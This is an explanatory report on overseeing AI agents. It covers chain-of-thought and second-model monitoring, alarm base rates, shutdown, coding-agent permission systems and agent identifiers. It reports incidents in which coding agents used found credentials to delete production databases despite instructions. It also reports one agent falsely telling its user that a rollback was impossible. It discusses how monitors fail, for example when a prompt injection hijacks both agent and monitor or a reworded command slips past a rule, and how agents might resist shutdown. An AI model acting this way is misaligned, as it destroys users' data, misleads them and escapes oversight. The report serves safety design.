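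Shavit and colleagues warned that future systems might perform better by reasoning in compressed forms that people can't read, but that this would make them significantly less safe and accountable. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly so it can do more computation before writing each word. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that OpenAI had made the technique respectable, and that other companies would take it further until nobody could follow the reasoning at all. They weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning.

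The white paper asks whether all agent reasoning should have to be in natural language. Such a rule would be hard to enforce if models can do much of their thinking without putting it into words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes only that developers disclose evidence on five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. One condition is that the model needs its chain of thought for complex reasoning. Disclosure wouldn't stop a company from adopting an opaque design, but its customers would know how much they could still learn from the model's written reasoning.

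Developers can also accidentally make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it then does. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded some models' chains of thought during training, and judged that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

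### Using a second model as a monitor

Since users can't read all of an agent's reasoning and actions, Shavit and colleagues propose that a second AI system monitor them. The scaffold sends this monitor the user's goal along with the agent's reasoning and actions, and the monitor checks whether they fit the goal. It would easily detect, for example, that an agent was buying a flight to Japan when the user had asked for baking supplies. The monitor could be a simple classifier that returns a score, or a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a judgment. The deployer can provide the monitor as a service, or users can set up their own.

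The possible responses to an alarm depend on when the monitor reads the agent's actions. If it checks each action beforehand, the scaffold can block a harmful one, but the agent has to wait for every check. If it reads the record later, it has the same weakness as a ledger, because the action has already happened. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the review arrived around 30 minutes later. Anthropic also reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. A warning could therefore arrive after the company had merged the code.

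Monitoring is also expensive. Shavit and colleagues calculate that using the same model to check everything the agent writes could double the computing bill, and increase it further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour that a larger one would catch, although recognising a bad action may be easier than producing a good one. Shavit and colleagues predict that price competition will push deployers to cut back on monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, "with significant compute cost", but a small deployer with thin margins may not be able to afford this.

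The privacy objection to monitoring is harder to answer. An agent's logs can contain its user's emails, accounts and medical questions, and a deployer that stores them for review can leak them. Users may censor themselves if they know that someone may read the logs. Shavit and colleagues also worry that monitoring could become a tool of centralised control, especially for authoritarian governments. A monitor that runs under the user's control avoids many of these problems, but it is useless against abuse because a scammer will switch it off.

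A monitor can also fail along with the agent it watches. If both read the same text, one prompt injection could hijack them both, and nobody would be alerted. A deployer could show the monitor only the agent's actions and no outside material, but that would make it harder for the monitor to identify why an action was wrong.

Models that resemble each other may miss the same problems even when nobody attacks them. In a simulation by AISI that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for each action, much as an agent's write-up sways a human reviewer. But OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. Other published tests found that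 reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

A sensible precaution would be to have one monitor read only the actions and another, preferably from a different developer, read the reasoning too. Limits on access to the reasoning can make this difficult. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full reasoning, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

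### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if harmful actions are rare. If a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 9 harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 | about 10,009 |
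| Not flagged | 1 | about 989,990 | about 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, finding those nine harmful actions takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks. A reviewer who has dismissed thousands of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because a monitor that caught all 10 would add only one real alarm. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless actions.

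Published scores do not always show the problem. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores monitoring by multiplying the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone. The monitor in the example would score 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89 out of 1. It would get the same score if half of all actions were harmful, even though nearly every alarm would then be real. The score is therefore useful for comparing monitors across tests with different mixtures of cases, but a deployer also needs to estimate how rare harmful actions are in its own business.

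Automatic blocking saves the reviewer's time, but false alarms block users' harmless actions. If each action independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 50-step task has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one.

A better approach is to check in stages. Suppose a second monitor with the same accuracy reviews the 10,009 flagged actions and makes its errors independently of the first. It would leave about 108 alarms, of which about 8 are real. A person could check those in an afternoon, but the second monitor would miss one more harmful action. Two monitors built on the same model tend to flag the same harmless actions and miss the same harmful ones, so in that case the second adds much less.

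Anthropic's internal pipeline has several layers, and people review roughly thirty summaries a week at the end of it, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 alarms would take more than six years, so the earlier layers have to correctly discard nearly everything.

Deployers can also improve the monitor itself. AISI built one to detect models cheating in its evaluations and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, since the monitor may still miss some cases. Finding test cases by hand is much harder when only one action in 100,000 is harmful. Help Net Security notes that companies may drop monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, although a good rule against a rare disaster would usually have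 that record.

### Turning an agent off

Shavit and colleagues call interruptibility crude but critical, because it still works when nobody understands what has gone wrong. They suggest requiring deployers to let users shut an agent down completely or stop a whole category of its actions, for example by revoking its access to a bank account.

Stopping the loop that runs the model is fairly easy, but it can leave a job half done. In the white paper's example, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when the user turns it off, so two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells those two people that the agent has stopped and the meeting may be off. The script has to be running before the agent stops. The script would also help if the agent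 crashed or lost its internet connection.

Fallbacks get harder to prepare as tasks grow. An agent halfway through moving a company's records between two databases might need another agent to finish or reverse the move, and the second agent would need its own fallback. Shavit and colleagues ask whether users should be responsible for making sure an action has a fallback before approving it. Stopping an agent may also do more harm than letting it continue, for example when a malfunctioning agent is still helping in a life-threatening emergency.

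Agents can also start other agents. Shavit and colleagues want the original user to be able to shut down every sub-agent, including those that sub-agents start. In practice, the deployer has to keep a list of the sub-agents and their credentials, because a sub-agent on another machine won't necessarily stop when its parent does.

An agent might also interfere with a shutdown, either through a malfunction or because it can't finish its task once it is off. Shavit and colleagues suggest designing agents to prioritize graceful shutdown over all other goals. In case that design fails, deployers should keep the off switch outside the agent's control. An agent that can edit its own scaffold or issue itself new credentials can undo a shutdown without any elaborate plan to survive.

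Sometimes the user can't or won't stop an agent. The white paper suggests that the deployer and the owner of the data centre or chips should also be able to stop it, and should be partly responsible for significant ongoing harm that they could have halted. To do this, they would need to know roughly what is running on their systems, which brings back the privacy problem. Agent identifiers might help them find the right agent without reading everyone's logs. Shavit and colleagues also suggest automatic shutdowns modelled on stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. A sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts might trigger a shutdown. Because the power to stop agents could also let a company police harmless uses, Shavit and colleagues ask how that power should be restricted.

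The power to stop an agent does little good if nobody knows whose job it is to use it. According to Help Net Security, the Oxford and SaferAI researchers looked for people with that job in public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit finishes, but no named role that would withdraw the model. Someone inside each company may hold that job, but outsiders can't check.

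In the worst case, nobody can stop the agent. It might have copied itself to computers beyond its user's control, or people might depend on it so heavily that turning it off would be like shutting down the electric grid. Shavit and colleagues propose holding developers, deployers and users accountable for harm even after they lose control, to give them a reason to prevent this. This incentive is weakest for small companies, which could go bankrupt long before they paid for a large disaster.

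### What the white paper leaves out

Shavit and colleagues don't claim that their practices are sufficient, and the lack of protection against hijackers weakens those practices. A message that hijacks an agent may also mislead its monitor, and the user may not read the ledger until the attacker has finished. OpenAI reports that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than Sol did, which makes such attacks harder but still possible.

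The white paper also describes four indirect effects that careful handling of individual agents may not prevent. Companies may adopt unreliable agents because they fear that competitors will do so first, even if all of them would rather wait. Agents may displace workers, and their benefits may go mainly to people and firms well placed to use them. If agents automate attacks more easily than defences, for example in cybersecurity, defenders who rely on people to review incidents may be overwhelmed, though agents could instead help defenders more. Agents built on similar models may also all fail at once. A lender whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time needs only a few staff to handle the failures, but those staff can't keep the business running if every copy of the chatbot fails on the same day.

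## Permission requests in coding agents

Shavit and colleagues worried in 2023 that people could end up approving agents' requests without really reviewing them. Coding agents have since provided the widest test of this concern, because they frequently ask users for approval and their developers can count how often users approve or refuse.

### How a permission system works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies three kinds of rule to its tool calls. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule sends the user an approval request, and an allow rule lets the call run. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. If a company denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a developer can't use an allow rule to make an exception for a harmless one, because the deny rule matches first. Most commands that only read files run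 without an approval request.

An approval request shows the user the command the agent wants to run, such as one that runs a project's tests. The user can approve it once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which usually saves a rule allowing similar commands in future sessions on the same project. Permissions therefore tend to loosen one rule at a time, without anyone reviewing the rules as a whole.

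The scaffold enforces these rules, so no justification the model generates can override them. But a rule for commands only checks the command's text. A rule against commands that begin with `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic recommends adding a sandbox when a restriction must not be bypassed.

Claude Code users can also turn off most permission requests by changing modes. Manual mode asks before most file edits, commands and network connections. Another mode lets the agent edit files in its working folder without asking, and a planning mode makes it propose changes before it edits anything. Bypass mode skips nearly every request, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines where the agent can't cause damage. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto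 mode as the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, so new users may now see few permission requests.

OpenAI's Codex runs commands freely inside a sandbox and requests approval only when it needs to cross the sandbox's boundary. Users can send those requests to a separate reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

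### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of how people supervise agents. It combines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents with data from Claude Code, including 500,000 sessions for some analyses. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the material, so they had Claude classify it. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, when Claude Code still asked permission for each action by default.

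Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but they do it by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step.

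There are more ordinary explanations for both trends. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Part of the increase in interruptions may be corrections that users used to make by refusing a command, since users who approve everything automatically have to interrupt the agent to correct it. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more input.

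The study can't show whether either style of supervision is safe, because it didn't measure how much harm the interruptions prevented or came too late to prevent. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping something dangerous, though some of the corrections may have done that.

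Anthropic's headline figures on customers' agents are less reassuring than they look. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in the sample, and Anthropic couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

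### Whether people read the requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presented for approval.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of requests. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer approves around 99%. Reviewers should be judged on whether they refuse the right requests, and Anthropic ran an experiment to test this.

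An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran the same commands past the auto mode classifier, the model that decides whether to block an action. The published totals give this breakdown:

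| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers also showed approval fatigue, with their catch rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding human review to the classifier would have caught only six more commands out of 1,053.

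The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at stake, so a developer guarding a live database might read permission requests more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product. But the testers did so much worse than the classifier that real developers could be several times more careful and still not match it.

With a catch rate this low, asking for permission is worthwhile only when a mistake would be expensive. In the earlier example, the agent gets one purchase in 1,000 wrong and each review costs a dollar. At a 13.6% catch rate, a request is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $7,350. At 5%, the threshold is $20,000.

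Fatigue also leads people to turn off the requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June, about half of active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands, many of them broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A company that adds another approval request may therefore end up with less oversight.

### Letting a classifier approve

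Auto mode immediately allows tools that can't change anything and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Its classifier checks all other actions, starting with a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews it again and reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tool outputs. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier and keeps instructions planted in tool outputs from reaching it. Anthropic got worse results when it included the omitted material, which fits AISI's finding that a monitor missed more violations when it was also given the agent's reasoning.

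The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. A false alarm causes little disruption because the agent normally finds another way to proceed, and the software asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

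Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. This is consistent with its later claim that auto mode does better than the average user, given how the average tester performed.

Evidence from real use also suggests that auto mode leads to less harm than manual approval, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. One limitation is that people choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work. Another is that a model graded the harm.

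*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Auto-review catches 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections. OpenAI tested safety on partly synthetic data because its internal traffic contains few dangerous cases. OpenAI and Anthropic used different test sets, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode against the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but in this test that was mostly due to the models themselves, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average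 without the classifier. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database that customers of PocketOS depended on. PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His account implies this date, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same one.

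The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from another company, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one command, which deleted the production data and the backups stored on the same volume within nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings.

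Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but the episode shows that written instructions against destructive actions, which Crane says were in place, didn't prevent one.

Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval. If it had asked, the user would have seen a web request containing the word "volumeDelete" and a long identifier, but nothing showing that the volume held live data. A careful reader might have refused it, but judging by Anthropic's experiment, most people would have approved it.

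A narrower credential would have been a more reliable defence, since a token that could only manage domains couldn't have deleted anything. Crane complains that Railway's tokens all had full powers. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. If the token had to manage domains for the live service, though, one restricted to that project might still have been able to delete its database. Crane proposes limiting tokens by type of operation as well, which would have prevented this.

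Railway could also have required confirmation before running the command. Crane suggests making the customer type the volume's name or answer a text message. An agent can type a name, so only a check through a separate channel would reliably have reached a person. Companies seldom delete whole databases, so people would be less likely to approve such a request out of fatigue than the requests in a coding tool. Railway could also have stated plainly what the volume contained. The drawback is that automated scripts rely on deletions going through without human approval.

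Separate backups wouldn't have stopped the deletion, but they would have limited the loss to changes made since the last copy. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps its own offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

After the PocketOS case, Railway instead extended its 48-hour deletion delay to commands sent by software. The delay lets customers undo deletions, but it had applied only to those made in the dashboard, and software commands took effect immediately. This had harmed another customer before the PocketOS case. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

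Of these controls, only the narrower credential would have prevented the outage without depending on a person's attention. The delay is the best backup because it protects every customer, including those who have left a powerful token unsecured. It only works if someone notices the problem within two days, and Crane noticed within minutes.

A 2025 incident at Replit, another maker of coding agents, shows the value of being able to undo an agent's actions. Vanlightly, a software blogger, recounts that Replit's agent deleted the production database of a user named Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing during a code freeze. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. Instructions did not stop the agent in either case.

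### Approving, interrupting or neither

The worry that people rubber-stamp requests has held up well for routine approvals. The reply that experienced users supervise by interrupting is reasonable for most coding work, where people can test the result and throw it away. It also fits the figures on plans, in which people do push back when asked about the direction of the work rather than a single command. On this basis, Anthropic argues that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but its experiment supports the point.

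Interrupting could not have stopped the action that destroyed PocketOS's data, because nobody can read a command, work out what it will do and stop it within nine seconds. The increase in interruptions is also not very large. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the same data show that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

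Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, conclude that human attention should go to the moments just before actions that are consequential, are hard to reverse or affect people other than the user. They examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about agents to see which controls each one clearly described. They found far more information about what agents can do than about how anyone would stop an action or repair its effects. Forty sources described how the agent's access to tools worked and 37 described records of its actions, but only six made clear where a person or policy could step in, and two explained how to recover from a mistake. The sample isn't representative, because Shi and DiFranzo picked sources with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have controls that they don't publish.

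### Checking evidence before an irreversible action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes relying less on anyone's judgement of the agent and more on facts that the agent can't fake. It models this on how institutions handle prescriptions for controlled drugs. The pharmacy needs proof of a valid licence and a check for drug interactions, but nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning.

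Under this scheme, the agent can plan freely but cannot carry out certain listed actions itself. To put new code into production, it first tells a central service what it intends to do, and the service returns a unique identifier and a list of the evidence required. The agent collects that evidence from independent systems. One confirms that the tests passed, another that two people approved the code, and a third that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each system uses its own cryptographic key to sign its statement, the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't forge a statement or reuse an old one. The central service verifies the signatures and applies a fixed policy. If everything is in order, it performs the action or issues a permit for that action alone, and otherwise it refuses.

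For PocketOS, the policy might have required proof that the volume belonged to staging or that a recent backup existed elsewhere, and the agent could have provided neither. The policy could also require a person's approval, and the other evidence would give that person a better basis for deciding than a line of code.

Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working demonstration but reports no trials in real use. He acknowledges that a signature proves that a system made a statement but not that the statement is true, and that the facts may change before the action takes place. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each satisfy the policy. Gathering evidence for every command would take too long, but the delay may be acceptable if only irreversible actions require it and they are as rare as Anthropic's 0.8% figure suggests. An agent would then stop for evidence about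 eight times in 1,000 tool calls.

The scheme also fails if the agent can obtain a credential that works without the central service, as the agent at PocketOS did. Somebody has to list the dangerous actions in advance, which Crane would have had trouble doing because he didn't know that a token for managing web domains could delete his database.

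## Identifying an agent and deciding who is liable

When an agent deletes data or buys the wrong thing, the people affected may not know whose agent it was. Attributability, the sixth practice in OpenAI's white paper, is meant to make an agent's actions traceable to a responsible person. Shavit and colleagues think it matters most when nobody can prevent the harm, such as when a criminal uses an agent to scam strangers. The criminal may hesitate if the victims can probably trace the scam.

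The white paper suggests giving each running agent a unique identifier, like a company's registration number, with information about its user and anyone else accountable for it. The identifier could also point to the model, its certifications, and the data centre and chip the agent runs on, which would help someone find the right machine to turn off. Identification would be optional in many settings, so that people could still use agents anonymously. In high-stakes dealings, such as payments or access to private data, the other party could refuse to begin until the agent had identified itself.

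### What an identifier contains

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI led three papers that develop much of the design. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Sessions with the same model can behave very differently because users give different instructions or an attacker has hijacked a session. A bank that could identify only the model would have to block every customer's agent running on that model to stop the hijacked one.

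In the simplest version, the identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. The deployer attaches a description of the system, a record of past incidents involving it, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or that it created. Chan and colleagues call such information an agent card in their paper on visibility. It could include the agent's goal, its permissions and the tools it can use, with more detail for riskier work.

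Existing ways of recognising customers don't identify agents well. An API token, which a program uses like a password, usually works at only one service, so a hotel site's operator can't tell that the agent flooding the site with requests is the one a forum blocked an hour earlier. IP addresses change, and several people may share one.

An agent's identifier doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding as a separate step that links the verified identity of a person or company to the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Auditors or deployers could also add certificates that state, for example, how often a person reviews the agent's work.

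The deployer is well placed to issue identifiers because it starts the sessions and sees what the agents do. But a user can connect sessions from two deployers into a larger agent on a private computer, and neither deployer would know that the larger agent exists.

### Checking one purchase

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to buy a $4,000 oven. Most of the checks in this example come from Chan and colleagues' proposals. When the session starts, the deployer creates an identifier and signs a record with its private cryptographic key. The record lists the deployer, the model and the agent's $5,000 spending limit. The owner's name stays in the deployer's files.

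The agent sends this record to the shop with its order. The encryption that already protects web traffic prevents anyone from altering the record on the way, perhaps to raise the spending limit. If somebody invents a record and claims that the deployer issued it, the shop can detect this by checking the signature against the deployer's public key, once a trusted third party has confirmed whose key it is. A thief might also copy a genuine record and attach it to another agent's order. To prevent this, the deployer has to bind the record cryptographically to the specific order it accompanies.

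These checks show who issued the record and which order it belongs to. The shop still has to decide whether it trusts the deployer, and the deployer may have made a mistake in the record.

Since the payment is large, the bank could also demand the identifier and hold the payment until the deployer confirms that the owner approved it. If the order turns out to be fraudulent, the shop can report the identifier to the deployer, which can stop the session and look up the owner's account. If other shops reported the same identifier, the deployer would know that one agent was causing the problems.

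The agent that bought the plane ticket to Japan would have passed most of these checks, because it was a genuine agent with permission to make purchases. Only the bank's request for confirmation could have caught the mistake, and that is another way of asking the user for approval. Identifiers are more useful for finding a responsible person afterwards than for detecting that an honest user's agent has misunderstood its task.

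Issuers also need to be able to revoke identifiers and certificates. A certificate that an agent is free of prompt injection may become false as soon as the agent opens its next email. The shop could ask the issuer before each order whether a certificate is still valid. Or the issuer could make credentials expire quickly and stop renewing those it wants to revoke. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system whose credentials last for minutes.

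Even minutes may be too long, since the agent in the PocketOS case deleted the database within nine seconds. Oswal and Cadeddu's system therefore also checks an off switch whenever an agent asks to act, so a shutdown takes effect at the next action. Every request has to wait for that check.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is turning similar ideas into guidance. Its February 2026 draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The NCCoE asked companies and public bodies how to identify agents and control what they can access.

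The paper received more than 600 responses, and NIST has since published two blog posts that draw on them. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need the same identity foundation that people and ordinary software rely on. On 27 October, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

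Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are higher. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Its permissions should also be separate from its decisions, so that a planted instruction that changes what the agent tries to do does not change its permissions.

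NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully satisfy every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a detailed practice guide. For now, NIST is releasing materials and taking comments on a rolling basis. (The project's title now says "SI" instead of "AI", because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence".)

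### Objections to identifiers

The most serious objection to identifying agents is surveillance. If agents do a person's shopping, correspondence and research, a record of the agents' actions is close to a record of the person's life. A long-lived identifier would let companies follow an agent between websites, as they now follow people with cookies. Governments could demand the names behind identifiers, which might discourage whistleblowers. Companies could also rank users by their agents' histories and unfairly refuse to serve some of them.

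Chan and colleagues respond mainly by proposing to require identifiers only where agents can do a lot of damage, such as in large payments. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments in which agents without identifiers can still use a service, perhaps with a cap on how many requests they make. Investigators could see anonymised records first and ask an independent adjudicator for names only when they had a compelling reason. These limits are sensible, but they work only if every later government and company keeps to them. An intermediary that held millions of names would also attract hackers.

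Websites might also accept identifiers only from a few large deployers, which would force everyone to use those companies. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service for people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would keep access open, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, and a service for agents with similarly limited checks would do little to show who is responsible for an agent. Checking people's identities as well would make the service slower and more intrusive.

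Criminals can also steal or borrow identifiers, and a victim of theft may then be falsely accused. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an identifier should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation. Certificates can be unreliable too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. One study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate.

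Oswal and Cadeddu expect that if a person has to register each agent that exists for a single task, companies will skip the registration or run the agent outside the system. Companies sometimes lend the agent an employee's credentials instead, and the logs then don't show which of them acted. Oswal and Cadeddu propose that the computing platform issue each credential automatically, based on what program is running and where. They work for a company that is piloting such a system privately, and they report no measured results.

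Issuing identifiers automatically solves the speed problem, but someone still has to connect thousands of short-lived identifiers to one user. Chan and colleagues propose linking each sub-agent's identifier to the agent that created it. A user could break that link by manually copying one session's contents into a new one.

Identifiers are least helpful to victims who never dealt with the agent. If an agent makes a scam call, the telephone company could check its identifier before connecting the call, so the victim wouldn't have to. But if an agent helps a hacker write an exploit and the hacker then uses the exploit without the agent, no service has any reason to ask for an identifier. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may need another approach.

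### Amazon v. Perplexity

A service can ask for identifiers only if it recognises that a visitor is an agent, and agents can use ordinary websites much as people do. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the agent in its Comet browser, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept sending it after Amazon objected. It filed the suit in federal court in California, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar state law.

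Perplexity replied that its agent acts for the customer, with the customer's permission, and so has the same right as the customer to visit the shop. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, since an agent doesn't look at adverts.

In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet's agent needed Amazon's authorisation as well as the customer's permission. She ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' password-protected accounts. The federal appeals court for the region paused her order later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge. Neither ruling was a final decision on the merits.

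The dispute concerns access, and Amazon did not have to show that the agent had bought anything by mistake, but it bears directly on Chan and colleagues' plan to have services enforce the use of identifiers. If Amazon's view prevails, the law will support a service that refuses unidentified agents, but the service could also use that power to exclude a competitor's agent that identifies itself honestly. If a customer's permission is enough for an agent to have access, services will be less able to require identifiers, and there will be less reason for agents to carry them.

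### Making someone answer for the harm

Shavit and colleagues want someone to be accountable for every harm an agent causes, because otherwise nobody has a financial reason to prevent it. The AI system can't be the only accountable party. Some legal scholars have proposed making agents legal persons and requiring them to carry insurance, which could compensate victims. But an agent has no money of its own, so a human or company would have to pay the premiums. Their incentive to take care would then depend on how accurately insurers priced the risk.

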